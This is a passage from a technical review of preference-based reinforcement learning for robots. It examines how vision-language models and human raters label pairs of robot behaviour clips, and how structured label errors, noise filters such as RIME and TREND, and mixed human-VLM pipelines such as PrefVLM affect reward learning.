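| Pairs, two prompts (RL-VLM-F) | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| Pairs, one prompt | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Lists of three | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Lists of four | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Lists of five | 81 | 54 | 26 |

Lists brought no consistent gain over pairs. The best result with lists beat the best result with pairs on two tasks, but the standard errors there were mostly between 12 and 20 points. Splitting each ranking into separate pairs worked about as well as the Plackett-Luce formula, with no significant difference on any task after correction for multiple tests. Ten preferences from one ranking probably carry much less information than ten separate labels, because misreading one image affects four of the preferences. An oracle baseline, which presumably used the simulator's reward, reached 100% on the door task and 88% on the button task, so VLM supervision fell far short on both.

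The choice of images seemed to matter more than the length of the list. Using one list of three images per session, Katkuri and colleagues compared random images with images chosen from different stages of the task. Average success at opening the drawer over three runs was 27% with random images and 93% with chosen ones. The true gain is probably smaller, because two more runs with random images reached 85% and 80%, which would raise their average to 49%. *CLARIFY* (2025) similarly found that choosing clearer pairs improved reward learning from labellers who skip difficult ones.

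### Comparing separately trained policies

SPEAR can choose only among images the robot has already produced. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, instead train the robot to behave in ways that are easier to tell apart. A policy that continues from its predecessor tends to resemble it, so DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after every update of the reward model and compares its behaviour with that of earlier policies. A second network learns from past abstentions which pairs a rater can judge, and the new policy earns part of its reward for being distinguishable:

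$$r = 0.4\,r_{\text{preference}} + 0.6\,r_{\text{distinguishable}}.$$

Kadokawa and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated four-legged robot that had to match a reference posture. They first showed five people pairs of videos and asked which video was closer to the reference. For the most similar pairs, people could not decide about 60% of the time, but more than 80% of the choices they did make were right. All five could decide once the difference was large. People therefore abstain on close pairs too, so a method built for VLMs might also save human raters time.

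Most of the training runs used a simulated annotator based on these answers. In the hardest condition, DAPPER needed more than three times as many queries without the reward for being distinguishable, and the methods that compared clips from a single policy failed to reach the target posture.

A smaller experiment used GPT-5 as the labeller. GPT-5 rarely chose "can't decide" on its own, so the prompt told it to choose that option unless a statistical test on its estimates of the robot's height and tilt showed a difference. Compared with the standard method, DAPPER cut abstentions from 46.9% to 23.6% of queries and raised the accuracy of the remaining labels from 61.9% to 84.7%. Per 100 queries, DAPPER got about 65 correct labels instead of 33, and 12 wrong ones instead of 20. The standard method learned almost nothing from its labels, while DAPPER matched the posture closely.

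The drawback is computing time, because DAPPER trained a new policy from scratch for every ten comparisons, and each policy took 12 to 13 minutes on 128 simulated robots. DAPPER still finished in about half the time of the fastest standard version because it needed far fewer rounds. A physical robot learning by practice could not start over so often, so SPEAR's approach is more practical there.

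## Sending doubtful VLM labels to people: PrefVLM

SPEAR queries only pairs that a VLM can probably judge. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefVLM, which combines VLM and human labels. A VLM labels every pair, PrefVLM checks each label against the reward model's prediction, and a person labels some of the pairs on which the two disagree.

The VLM is LIV, a model of the same kind as CLIP but built for robotics. It cannot answer questions or abstain, and its labels are noisy but very cheap. The system adds these steps to PEBBLE's training loop:

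1. The system draws pairs of 50-step clips from the stored experience.
2. LIV compares every image in a clip with a sentence such as "Push and open a window". The clip with the higher total similarity gets the label.
3. A sorting rule compares each label with the reward model's prediction and keeps the label, reverses it or marks it as doubtful.
4. A person labels a random sample of the doubtful pairs.
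5. The reward model trains on the kept labels, the reversed labels and the human labels.
6. The human labels also adapt the VLM, which then labels the next pairs.

Only LIV receives images. The policy and the reward model receive the usual Meta-World state readings.

### Sorting labels by disagreement

The rule measures disagreement by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. For a label $y$ and a prediction $P$ over the two possible answers,

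$$D_{KL}(y \,\|\, P) = \sum_i y_i \ln \frac{y_i}{P_i}.$$

A label for clip A puts all its probability on A, so the sum reduces to $-\ln P(A)$, which is the cross-entropy loss on that label.

PrefVLM reverses a label when the divergence exceeds 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, which happens when the reward model gives the label less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right. It keeps a label when the divergence is below a second threshold that moves during training:

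$$\tau = -\ln \rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho + \beta s.$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels accepted at the last update, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergences. The factor $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1, so the rule allows more disagreement early on. If $\rho = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, the threshold is 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. In each pair below, the VLM chose clip A.

| Reward model's sums for A and B | Predicted chance that A is better | Divergence | Result |
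|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 73% | 0.31 | Label kept |
| 3 and 3 | 50% | 0.69 | Label kept |
| 1 and 4 | 4.7% | 3.05 | May go to a person |
| 0 and 8 | 0.03% | 8.00 | Label changed to B |

A gap of 8 is not extreme. The reward model scores each step between −1 and 1, so over 50 steps this gap averages only 0.16 per step.

PrefVLM at this threshold also keeps the VLM's label, without asking a person, when the two sums are equal and the reward model predicts no preference. Wang and colleagues found that VLM labels are least reliable on pairs with similar progress, and a good reward model's predictions for those pairs are near even. If LIV also errs on such pairs, many of its worst labels may pass the check. A threshold below 0.69 would send those pairs to people, but people also find them hard to label.

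### When the reward model should overrule a label

The rule comes from RIME, an algorithm for learning from raters who make mistakes (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). It relies on evidence that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a label that contradicts the pattern learned so far is suspect.

Cheng and colleagues derive the threshold by assuming that the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The reward model then gives the right answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$ for a wrong label. The divergence of a wrong label is therefore at least

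$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, correct labels have divergences of at most 0.1 and wrong ones at least 2.35, so they are easy to separate. With $\rho = 1$, correct labels can reach 1 while wrong ones can be as low as 0.46. The two ranges are separate only when $\rho$ is below ln 2 (about 0.69), which means the reward model already favours the right clip in every correctly labelled pair. In practice nobody knows which labels are correct, so RIME calculates $\rho$ from the labels it has accepted, including any wrong ones.

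The method relies on a weaker assumption, that the reward model is right more often than the labels it overrules. When the model contradicts a label and one clip really is better, either the model or the label is right, but not both. Reversing 100 such labels therefore improves the data if the model is right on more than 50 of the pairs and worsens it if the model is right on fewer.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME mainly with scripted teachers whose labels they reversed at random. With 30% of 20,000 labels wrong, RIME succeeded at pressing a button 80% of the time, compared with 22% for PEBBLE. Success fell to 51% without RIME's own label reversal and to 35% without its lower threshold. Results varied widely between runs. RIME also still needed many labels, and with half as many at the same error rate, it succeeded 39% of the time.

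In a smaller test, five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels for a simulated hopping robot. Almost 40% of the labels contradicted a hand-written reward, but RIME still learned repeated backflips. Some of these may have been reasonable differences of opinion about what makes a good backflip.

This method works well with random errors because they form no pattern for the reward model to learn. But VLM errors do form patterns, and *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) found that RIME often performs worse with such feature-dependent noise.

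PrefVLM's reward model receives exact object positions, which its VLM, LIV, must extract from an image. This makes it more plausible that the reward model is right when the two disagree. A robot with only a camera would not have these exact positions, and its reward model might miss the same details as the VLM.

### Adapting the VLM

PrefVLM keeps LIV frozen and trains two small networks on top of it, one for the text embedding and one for the image embedding. These networks change how LIV's features contribute to the similarity score. PrefVLM trains them on the human labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, using a clip's total similarity in place of its total reward.

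A second loss needs no labels. From the adapted embeddings $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ of two consecutive images, a small network $f$ predicts the action $a_t$ that the robot took between them:

$$\|f(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\|^2.$$

If the gripper moves left between two frames, the embeddings must contain enough information about its position to reveal the movement. REED's loss works in the other direction, from the action to the next frame. Both losses train the features to represent movement, but not to distinguish good movements from bad ones.

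Without the action loss, success rose at first and then declined. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the human labels come from early, poor behaviour, so the adapted VLM becomes less reliable as the policy improves. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes ROVED, a later version of the system, and its labelling schedule shows how early the human labels can run out. Training starts with 250 labels from the oracle, the paper's term for a person or a stronger model that labels the doubtful pairs. ROVED then asks the oracle about at most 32 of the 128 new pairs in each session. At that rate, a budget of 1,000 oracle labels lasts about 24 sessions, or 72,000 steps of practice. The total budget of 30,000 labels would last about 230 sessions.

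When the VLM was left unadapted in ROVED, success similarly rose and then fell. Choosing pairs for the oracle at random did less harm. In both versions of the system, random choice did worse than choosing doubtful pairs but could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of oracle labels. Much of the gain over PEBBLE therefore seems to come from the adapted VLM's labels, and choosing which pairs to send to the oracle improves results further.

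### How many labels it saves

The 2025 experiments covered five Meta-World tasks of opening or closing doors, drawers and windows. PrefVLM used 1,000 labels described as human and up to 29,000 from LIV. On every task, it matched PEBBLE trained on 2,000 human labels and beat PEBBLE trained on 1,000. Using LIV's similarity directly as the reward failed, as did training PEBBLE on LIV's labels alone.

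The claim that PrefVLM halves human labelling rests on these comparisons. The main tests ran PEBBLE with only two label budgets, so it is unknown whether 1,200 or 1,500 labels would have been enough. If so, the saving could be well below half.

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) extended the tests to eight tasks with its method, ROVED. The project page lists oracle label counts for four of them. On each of the four, ROVED needed fewer labels than PEBBLE to reach the same performance.

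| Task | ROVED | PEBBLE, smaller budget | PEBBLE, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a door | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Closing a window | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Pressing a button | 1,500 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 |

The drawer task gives the best evidence of a large saving in labels. ROVED used 80% fewer labels than PEBBLE's larger budget and 67% fewer than its smaller one, with which PEBBLE learned a worse policy. ROVED still needed 5,000 comparisons, which is a lot of human labeling for one simulated task.

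An adapted VLM can also help with a new task. In the 2025 tests, PrefVLM started from a VLM adapted to closing a door when learning to close a drawer, and from one adapted to closing a window when learning to open it. With 500 new human labels, PrefVLM matched PEBBLE with 2,000. The adaptation helped with the window even though the two tasks have opposite goals, presumably because it made the window's position easier to read from the image, while the sentence still determined which position was better.

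Ghosh and colleagues count this as a 75% saving, but this figure leaves out the labels for the earlier task. If the earlier task took 1,000 labels, PrefVLM used 1,500 for the two tasks and PEBBLE 4,000, a saving of 62.5%. PEBBLE also learned the second task from scratch. A reward model pretrained on related tasks, as in the experiments of Hejna and Sadigh, would have been a stronger baseline.

### Who supplied the human labels

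The 2025 paper calls the labels human but mentions no participants, instructions or rating procedure. PrefVLM, its variant with randomly chosen pairs and the two PEBBLE baselines together used 5,000 labels for each run of a task in the main comparison. Five runs on each of five tasks make 125,000 labels, which alone would have taken people about 140 hours at the pace of the 2017 backflip experiment.

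A scripted teacher almost certainly supplied PrefVLM's "human" labels, as in PEBBLE's benchmark tests. Lee and colleagues gave at most 200 labels by hand for any one behaviour. The 2026 paper replaces "human" with "oracle" almost throughout. PrefVLM halved the number of labels needed from the teacher, but these were probably error-free answers computed from the simulator's reward. Neither version of the system was tested with a scripted teacher that gave deliberately wrong answers.

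One experiment with ROVED did use an oracle that makes mistakes. On a few tasks, Gemini-1.5-Pro labeled the doubtful pairs, using single images instead of clips. ROVED matched or beat RL-VLM-F with 10,000 Gemini labels instead of 20,000. Gemini took about five seconds per query and LIV took less than a hundredth of a second, so this would save almost 14 hours per run if the queries ran one after another.

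The result suggests that ROVED can tolerate some errors from its oracle. However, Ghosh and colleagues did not measure how many of Gemini's answers were wrong or repeat the runs with correct answers. The experiment probably did not test label reversal either. With single images, the reward model's bounded scores limit the divergence to 2.13, far below the reversal threshold of 6.9.

### How one error leads to another

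A wrong VLM label can change the reward model that is later used to check the VLM's labels. Suppose LIV rates clips higher when the gripper hovers near a drawer handle, even if the drawer stays closed. The reward model learns this from the early labels and scores hovering 2 points above opening the drawer. If LIV then labels hovering as better, the divergence is only 0.13, so PrefVLM keeps the wrong label. If LIV correctly labels opening the drawer as better, the divergence is 2.13 and the pair may go to a person, who can confirm the label. If the reward model's gap grew to 8, PrefVLM would reverse that correct label without sending it to a person.

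People therefore don't see the errors that the VLM and the reward model share, or the pairs on which the reward model is most confidently wrong. In one of the 2025 ablations, which supports this concern, Ghosh and colleagues applied the sorting rule to LIV's labels without any human labels. Success hardly improved, and they concluded that filtering had amplified the errors. However, PrefVLM repeats the sorting every time it updates the reward model, so a wrongly reversed label can be restored if the reward model improves.

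These errors can also spread through the policy. It trains on the reward model's scores, so if hovering is rewarded, the policy produces more clips of hovering. Later pairs contain fewer examples of an open drawer, and the person has fewer chances to correct the reward.

A wrong human label affects both the reward model and the VLM. The rule was designed to catch raters' mistakes, and RIME uses it to filter their labels, but PrefVLM trains on every human label without a check. If a rater consistently prefers fast movements to careful ones, the reward model learns that preference directly and the adapted VLM applies it to new pairs. The two models then agree, so the divergence is small and PrefVLM keeps the VLM's labels. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are correct than it would be if LIV stayed unadapted, because both models have learned from the same person.

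When people provide 1,000 of 30,000 labels, the VLM provides 29 labels for each human one. An occasional human error may have little effect, but a consistent bias could influence a large share of the VLM's labels. The bias could also carry over to the next task with the adapted VLM. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that bias in human feedback can reach the VLM and then the policy, and they suggest standardised feedback for industrial uses.

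Sending people a small random sample of the kept and reversed labels would help detect these errors, especially if a different person relabeled them. With a scripted teacher, the same check would require no human effort, but neither paper reports how accurate LIV's labels were before and after adaptation, or how many of the reversals were correct.

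## When the model's errors and the rater's errors meet

In PrefVLM, a person's mistake can enter the training data directly or through a VLM that has learned to reproduce it. When mistakes are random, simple arithmetic is enough to calculate the harm from each route. That calculation no longer holds when people and models mislabel the same pairs, or when a labeller's mistakes follow a pattern.

### Chains and mixtures

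Suppose a rater answers a share $a$ of pairs wrongly, and a model that imitates the rater departs from the rater's answer on a share $b$. A pair has only two possible answers, so a second mistake cancels the first, and the model's label is wrong only when exactly one of the two has occurred. If the mistakes are independent, the model's error rate is

$$e = a(1-b) + b(1-a).$$

With $a$ = 10% and $b$ = 20%, this comes to 8% + 18% = 26%.

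Now count a label for the better clip as +1 and a label for the worse clip as −1. The average label is then $1-2e$, which is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses. In a chain, these averages multiply:

$$1-2e = (1-2a)(1-2b) = 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48.$$

Any two clips also differ in ways unrelated to the task, such as how the arm swings, and only an average over many labels separates the relevant difference from this irrelevant variation. Wrong labels shrink the relevant difference to 48% of its size but leave the irrelevant variation unchanged. Because the variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, compensating takes about 1/0.48², or 4.3, times as many labels. This is the product of the 1.6 times as many needed for the rater's errors alone and the 2.8 times as many for the model's alone, even though the two error rates nearly add.

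The formula overestimates the effect of a rater's random errors. A model fitted to many labels from one rater averages out these errors and can end up more accurate than the rater, but averaging does not remove a consistent bias.

When a VLM and a person each label some of the pairs, the overall error rate is a weighted average of their error rates. If a VLM labels 30,000 pairs with a 20% error rate, 6,000 labels are wrong. If a person with a 10% error rate then relabels 1,000 pairs chosen at random, the total falls to 5,900. If the person instead relabels 1,000 doubtful pairs, on which the VLM is wrong half the time, the total falls to 5,600. That assumes the person's error rate is still 10% on the doubtful pairs. If it is 30%, which is plausible if those pairs are hard for people too, the total is 5,800.

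### Mistakes on the same pairs

Two labellers can also check each other by labelling the same pairs. If their mistakes are independent, the rater and the VLM in this example agree on 74% of pairs, and 97% of the labels they agree on are right. If instead the VLM gets wrong every pair that the rater gets wrong, they agree on 90% of pairs, but only 89% of those labels are right, which is slightly worse than trusting the rater alone.

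More labels may not help either. If every kind of pair has a 26% chance of a wrong label, a majority of 11 labels on pairs of the same kind is right 96% of the time, and further labels make it more reliable. But the overall error rate is also 26% if 60% of pairs always get the right label and the other 40% get the wrong one 65% of the time. On those harder pairs, a majority of 11 labels is right only 15% of the time, and a majority of 101 labels about once in a thousand. Extra labels then make the reward model's wrong predictions more confident, and a test with labels from the same source will not reveal the problem.

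The error rate alone is a poor predictor of how much wrong labels will lower task success. A 30% error rate should require 6.25 times as many labels, but when Luu and colleagues tested PLARE, about 30% wrong labels lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points on one task and 18 on another.

### Simulated raters who make mistakes

Researchers rarely know which of a real person's answers are wrong, so most experiments on rater error simulate the rater. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, provided a standard set of imperfect scripted teachers. Given the true rewards of two clips, A and B, the program works through four steps:

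1. If both clips earn less than a set amount, it skips the pair.
2. If the two rewards differ by less than a set amount, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a clip at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities that depend on a rationality constant $\beta$ and a discount $\gamma$.
4. It reverses the choice with probability $\epsilon$.

For clips of $H$ steps with rewards $r_t$, the probability in the third step is

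$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta G_A}}{e^{\beta G_A} + e^{\beta G_B}}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t.$$

Each imperfect teacher changes one of these settings. The "mistake" teacher reverses 10% of its answers. The "myopic" teacher uses $\gamma$ = 0.9, so a reward ten steps before the end of the clip counts for 35% of its value. Another teacher skips poor pairs, and another calls ties. The "stochastic" teacher uses $\beta$ = 1, which makes it wrong 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5, so its errors already fall mostly on close pairs.

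In ten runs per setting on two walking and two manipulation tasks, the mistake and stochastic teachers often made learning much worse. On the walking quadruped, teachers that skipped pairs or called ties could be more useful than one that answered perfectly. Lee and colleagues used state readings rather than images because images add their own difficulties. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* adapts five of the teachers' noise types to good-or-bad ratings of single clips, and in one test draws a new type at random for every label.

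Cheng and colleagues used the mistake teacher to test RIME, the algorithm behind PrefVLM's sorting rule, and their results offer a rough check of the arithmetic. Going from 20% to 30% wrong labels cuts the average label from 0.6 to 0.4, so making up the loss should take 2.25 times as many labels. The table shows their results when they only doubled the number of labels.

| Task | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice the labels |
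|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 labels (return) | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 labels (return) | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Pressing a button, 10,000 labels (success) | 92% | 39% | 80% |

Doubling recovered most, but not all, of the loss on each of the three tasks, roughly as the formula predicts. The agreement is only loose, because scores vary a lot between runs and RIME filters its labels. Still, it suggests that the formula is usable when errors are uniform.

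RIME also performed well with the myopic teacher, whose errors do follow a pattern. On the walker, RIME scored 952 and PEBBLE scored 763. The gap was narrower with perfect labels, where they scored 959 and 877.

### When errors follow features

Li and colleagues varied which pairs were mislabelled while holding the share of wrong labels fixed. A scripted teacher labelled every pair correctly, then a program reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels according to one of nine rules. The main experiments trained RIME on three simulated robots, with five runs per setting. They used 1,000 labels each for the walker and the HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and 4,000 for the quadruped.

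One rule reversed labels uniformly at random. Two others reversed labels on pairs of similar clips. One of these measured similarity by the distance between raw state and action readings, and the other by the distance between features learned by a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress clips and reconstruct them. A "margin" rule reversed the labels on pairs for which the reward model's prediction was closest to even. Another rule targeted differences in joint torques. Three hybrids each combined the margin rule with one of the others. The last rule, an artificial attack, used the true answers to reverse the labels that RIME was least likely to detect as wrong.

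The table gives final returns, with PEBBLE in the last column for comparison.

| Pairs with reversed labels | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Walker, 40% | PEBBLE, HalfCheetah, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair (uniform) | 652 | 309 | 120 | 234 |
| Close in raw readings | 585 | 270 | 360 | 231 |
| Close in learned features | 601 | 212 | 94 | 239 |
| Reward model unsure | 550 | 2 | 113 | 188 |
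| Close in raw readings, model unsure | 562 | 0 | 170 | 280 |
| Close in learned features, model unsure | 569 | 251 | 84 | 344 |
| Different torques | 642 | 114 | 271 | 135 |
| Different torques, model unsure | 522 | 79 | 90 | 56 |
| Least suspicious to RIME | 565 | 26 | 217 | – |

At a 10% error rate, structured noise gave a lower return than uniform noise in 20 of 24 comparisons, or 83%. On three Meta-World tasks, it did so in all 15. These counts overstate the evidence, because all eight kinds of structured noise on a task are compared with the same uniform baseline, and five lucky runs of that baseline would tip all eight comparisons. With 20% wrong labels, structured noise gave the lower return in only 46% of comparisons on the walking and running tasks. For the hybrid based on torques, Li and colleagues also tuned the balance between its two parts separately for each task and error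 rate, apparently to find the most damaging setting.

The collapse on HalfCheetah is too large to be chance. With 40% of labels wrong, RIME's return dropped from 309 under uniform noise to 0.04 when the errors fell on similar clips that the reward model was unsure about. PEBBLE, which has no filter, scored 280 with the same kind of errors. This suggests that the labels were still usable and that RIME's filter caused the collapse.

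RIME keeps labels that roughly fit the reward model's prediction and flags those that contradict it. When the prediction is close to even, both possible labels fit about equally well, so a wrong label probably passes as easily as a right one. The margin rule also reverses every label in the uncertain group, so the errors there cannot average out. Once the reward model has learned from these errors, its predictions on similar pairs shift toward the wrong answer, and RIME may start rejecting correct labels that contradict them. PEBBLE keeps those labels, so they can still correct the reward.

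The same reversal occurs on Meta-World's hammer task. With 20% uniform label noise, RIME scored higher than PEBBLE (2,616 to 1,608). When the 20% of labels that were reversed came from close pairs that the reward model was unsure about, PEBBLE scored higher (2,129 to 954).

It is less clear how often the filter backfires. Li and colleagues compared RIME with three methods that have no noise filter, and report that RIME was not the best of the four in 94% of settings on the HalfCheetah, 63% on the walker and 56% on the quadruped. However, four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, so RIME did better than chance on the walker and quadruped. Compared with PEBBLE only, RIME had lower published returns under structured noise in 18 of 28 settings on the HalfCheetah, 8 of 28 on the walker and 4 of 28 on the quadruped. Overall, the filter still helps more often than it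 hurts, but it can fail completely.

SURF often did worst of the three unfiltered methods. It trains the reward model on the model's own confident predictions as extra labels, and Li and colleagues suspect that this amplified the teacher's errors.

Some patterns of labelling error do less harm than uniform noise. In the Meta-World version of the torque rule, errors depended on how far the gripper moved. With 40% of labels wrong on the button task, RIME earned 2,907 under this rule and 1,238 under uniform noise. Li and colleagues suggest that such a simple pattern makes the wrong labels easier for RIME to recognise.

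The margin rule is also somewhat artificial, since a person doesn't know which pairs of clips the reward model gives similar scores. But people find it hard to rank clips of similar quality, and a good reward model scores such clips similarly. As the reward model improves, the pairs it scores similarly should therefore overlap more with the pairs people find hard to rank.

### Close in state and close in features

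Errors on close pairs should be fairly harmless if "close" refers to the raw readings. Two clips with nearly the same positions and speeds should usually get nearly the same reward, so reversing their order requires only a small change in the scores.

A learned feature space can place two clips of very different quality close together. For the HalfCheetah, the autoencoder compressed 1,150 readings into 128 numbers. It had to keep what helps to reconstruct a clip, which may not be what determines the reward. Similarly, a frozen image model can give an open and a closed drawer almost the same embedding.

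Suppose the true sums of reward differ by 0.1 for one pair of clips and by 3 for another, and the reward model has learned both gaps correctly. It then gives the better clip a probability of 52% in the first pair and 95% in the second. If a label is reversed, its gradient on the scores is proportional to these probabilities, so it is 1.8 times as large for the second pair. To fit the reversed label, the reward model must also close a gap 30 times as wide, which will distort the scores of other clips.

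Li and colleagues use a version of this argument to explain why noise based on learned features seemed harder to handle. Their final returns only partly support it. Errors on pairs with similar learned features gave the lower return in three of four comparisons on HalfCheetah, but in only one of four on each of the other two tasks. The mechanism is plausible and matters for reward models built on pretrained features, but this experiment does not establish it.

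If the labeller and the reward model use the same features, the reward model cannot tell apart the pairs that the labeller confuses, so labels on those pairs have little effect on the model, whether they are right or wrong. If their features differ, the reward model may be able to learn the labeller's mistakes, but it can also learn from corrected labels.

Li and colleagues found a remedy for errors on similar clips. On the walker, they gave less weight to the most similar pairs or dropped them, which consistently improved on RIME when they knew the error rate. When they didn't know it, training on only the half of the pairs least likely to be wrong helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. Both versions assume that the engineer knows which kind of pair the labeller gets wrong. This assumption partly holds for VLMs, which err more often on images that look alike.

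### A labeller wrong on almost half the pairs

The main experiments used state readings and artificial errors. In a smaller test with images, Li and colleagues took labels from the 7, 32 and 72 billion parameter versions of the VLM Qwen2.5-VL. For comparison, they also trained on labels with uniform errors at the same rate. Higher returns are better in both the football task and CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, but CartPole returns are negative, so better ones are closer to zero.

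| | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, wrong labels | 46% | 7% | 1% |
| CartPole, return with VLM errors | −201 | −158 | −46 |
| CartPole, return with uniform errors | −2,237 | −22 | −23 |
| Football, wrong labels | 46% | 36% | 30% |
| Football, return with VLM errors | 5 | 301 | 85 |
| Football, return with uniform errors | 67 | 362 | 3 |

The smallest VLM was wrong on 46% of the CartPole pairs and still trained a decent policy, while the same share of errors spread evenly across the pairs ruined learning. Li and colleagues explain that most of the VLM's errors fell on images in which the pole leaned at almost the same angle. Getting those pairs wrong does little harm, because the reward still rises and falls correctly over larger changes in angle.

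With uniform errors at 45.8%, the average label is only 0.084, so learning would take about 140 times as many labels as with perfect ones. A VLM that guessed on 92% of pairs and was always right on the remaining 8%, those with the largest differences, would have about the same error rate, but its useful labels would contain no errors.

Errors from the larger VLMs appeared more harmful than uniform noise, although errors from the same labeller family were much less harmful than uniform noise at a different error rate. With 7% wrong labels, the policy trained on VLM labels scored −158, and the one trained with uniform errors scored −22. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each, so it is hard to tell a real reversal from an unlucky run.

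No VLM produced a policy that solved the football task. The VLMs mislabeled some pairs that should have been easy. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal in one image, but the VLM described it as out of view and preferred the other image. Such mistakes reverse a large difference in reward. The 72B model gave fewer wrong labels than the 32B model but led to a lower return, although these results again come from single runs.

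### Filtering VLM labels with three reward models

In RIME, the same reward model filters the labels and learns from them. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) instead trains three reward models with different starting weights, and each one filters labels for another. In each batch, the first model picks the 60% of pairs on which its loss is smallest, and the second trains on them. The second picks pairs for the third in the same way, and the third picks for the first. If one model has learned to fit a wrong label, another model's loss on that label may still be high enough to filter it out.

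TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. The policy first learns to imitate these demonstrations, which then make up between a quarter and a half of each batch it trains on. Any errors in the demonstrations are unrelated to the errors in the preference labels.

The first tests used uniform noise. On the hammer task, 40 of every 100 labels were wrong. Selection kept roughly 60 of the 100 for training, of which about 48 (80%) were right and 12 were wrong. Counting a right label as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average label rose from 0.2 to 0.6. By the arithmetic above, the 60 selected labels are about 5.4 times as useful as the original 100.

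With the same error rate on the button task, PEBBLE failed completely. Adding the three-way selection raised success to about 40%, and also adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. A demonstration without the selection did not produce strong performance. On the hammer task, having each model filter labels for its own training worked better than no filter but worse than having it pass the filtered labels to another model.

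Huang and colleagues then took labels from Gemini-1.5-Flash for opening a drawer, and found that 36.4% were wrong. With these labels, RL-VLM-F succeeded about 20% of the time, or about 40% with one demonstration added, while TREND succeeded about 90% of the time. This is better evidence than the uniform tests because a real VLM made the errors. It is also evidence against concluding that filters generally fail on structured errors. But it covers only one task, and TREND normally uses two demonstrations for that task, so part of its advantage over RL-VLM-F may come from the extra demonstration.

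According to Huang and colleagues, the original RL-VLM-F experiments started every episode from the same position, while their own tests varied the arm's starting position and the goal's location. This difference is another explanation for RL-VLM-F's low score, and it could account for some of the disagreement between earlier reruns.

On the hammer and button tasks, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and both TREND and RL-VLM-F performed poorly. Agreement between reward models can filter out wrong labels only if the labels are right more often than wrong, either on average or at least on enough recognisable pairs. Li and colleagues left TREND out of their comparison because its code was not available, so nobody has tested TREND on the structured errors that made RIME fail.

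### Varying the features and the labels together

Finding out whether a pretrained model's errors add to a rater's errors or multiply them would require an experiment that varies both. It could train reward models on good and poor frozen image features, each with accurate and inaccurate raters, and compare the four results. No published experiment on robot control seems to have done this.

Ghosh and colleagues replaced LIV with another embedding model, DecisionNCE, and got slightly better results on the sweeping task, but they did not vary the oracle's error rate at the same time. Metcalf and colleagues varied both the model and the error rate in a limited way, and wrong labels reduced REED's lead over PEBBLE. However, REED's features came from the robot's own experience and from state readings, not from a pretrained vision model.

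*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tests the interaction more closely. In one task, a simulated robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. The reward model received hand-chosen readings, some of which had no bearing on the true reward, such as the robot's joint angles. Tien and colleagues trained it with and without the irrelevant readings, using either perfect labels or labels from B-Pref's stochastic teacher. The table shows how far the trained policy's behaviour had moved from that in the labelled clips.

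| Input to the reward model | Perfect labels | Stochastic labels |
|---|---|---|
| With irrelevant readings | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Without them | 7.0 | 8.0 |

Label errors raised the figure by 8.5 when the irrelevant readings were present and by only 1.1 when they were not. Tien and colleagues describe the effect as compounding, and the policy's performance also dropped sharply when both problems were present. A likely reason is that irrelevant readings give the reward model more ways to fit a wrong label. A pretrained image embedding contains a lot of irrelevant information, such as lighting and background, so it might have the same effect, though the experiment doesn't test this.

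The damage was also far greater than the error rate would suggest. In one set of runs, the stochastic teacher mislabelled less than 3% of pairs. If those errors were uniform, about 12% more labels should have been enough to offset them. Instead, adding labels from this teacher seemed to make the policy worse, even though the share of wrong labels stayed the same. The problem did not show up in validation accuracy. Some reward models that ordered 99.5% of validation pairs correctly produced worse policies than models trained on less data that ordered 98.5% correctly.

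Outside robot control, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) trains language reward models of several sizes with 30% of labels reversed at random, and finds them fairly robust. This result fits the idea that plentiful data can make up for uniform errors, but the study varies model size and does not test structured errors.

In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) studied structured errors in medical image labels by training small classifiers on frozen vision features, including DINOv2's, to recognise skin lesions and blood cells. They tested the assumption behind both RIME and TREND that wrong labels produce larger losses than right ones. With the skin images and frozen DINOv2 features, the losses on right and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%, compared with the 20% to 30% they cite for systems that also adapt the image model.

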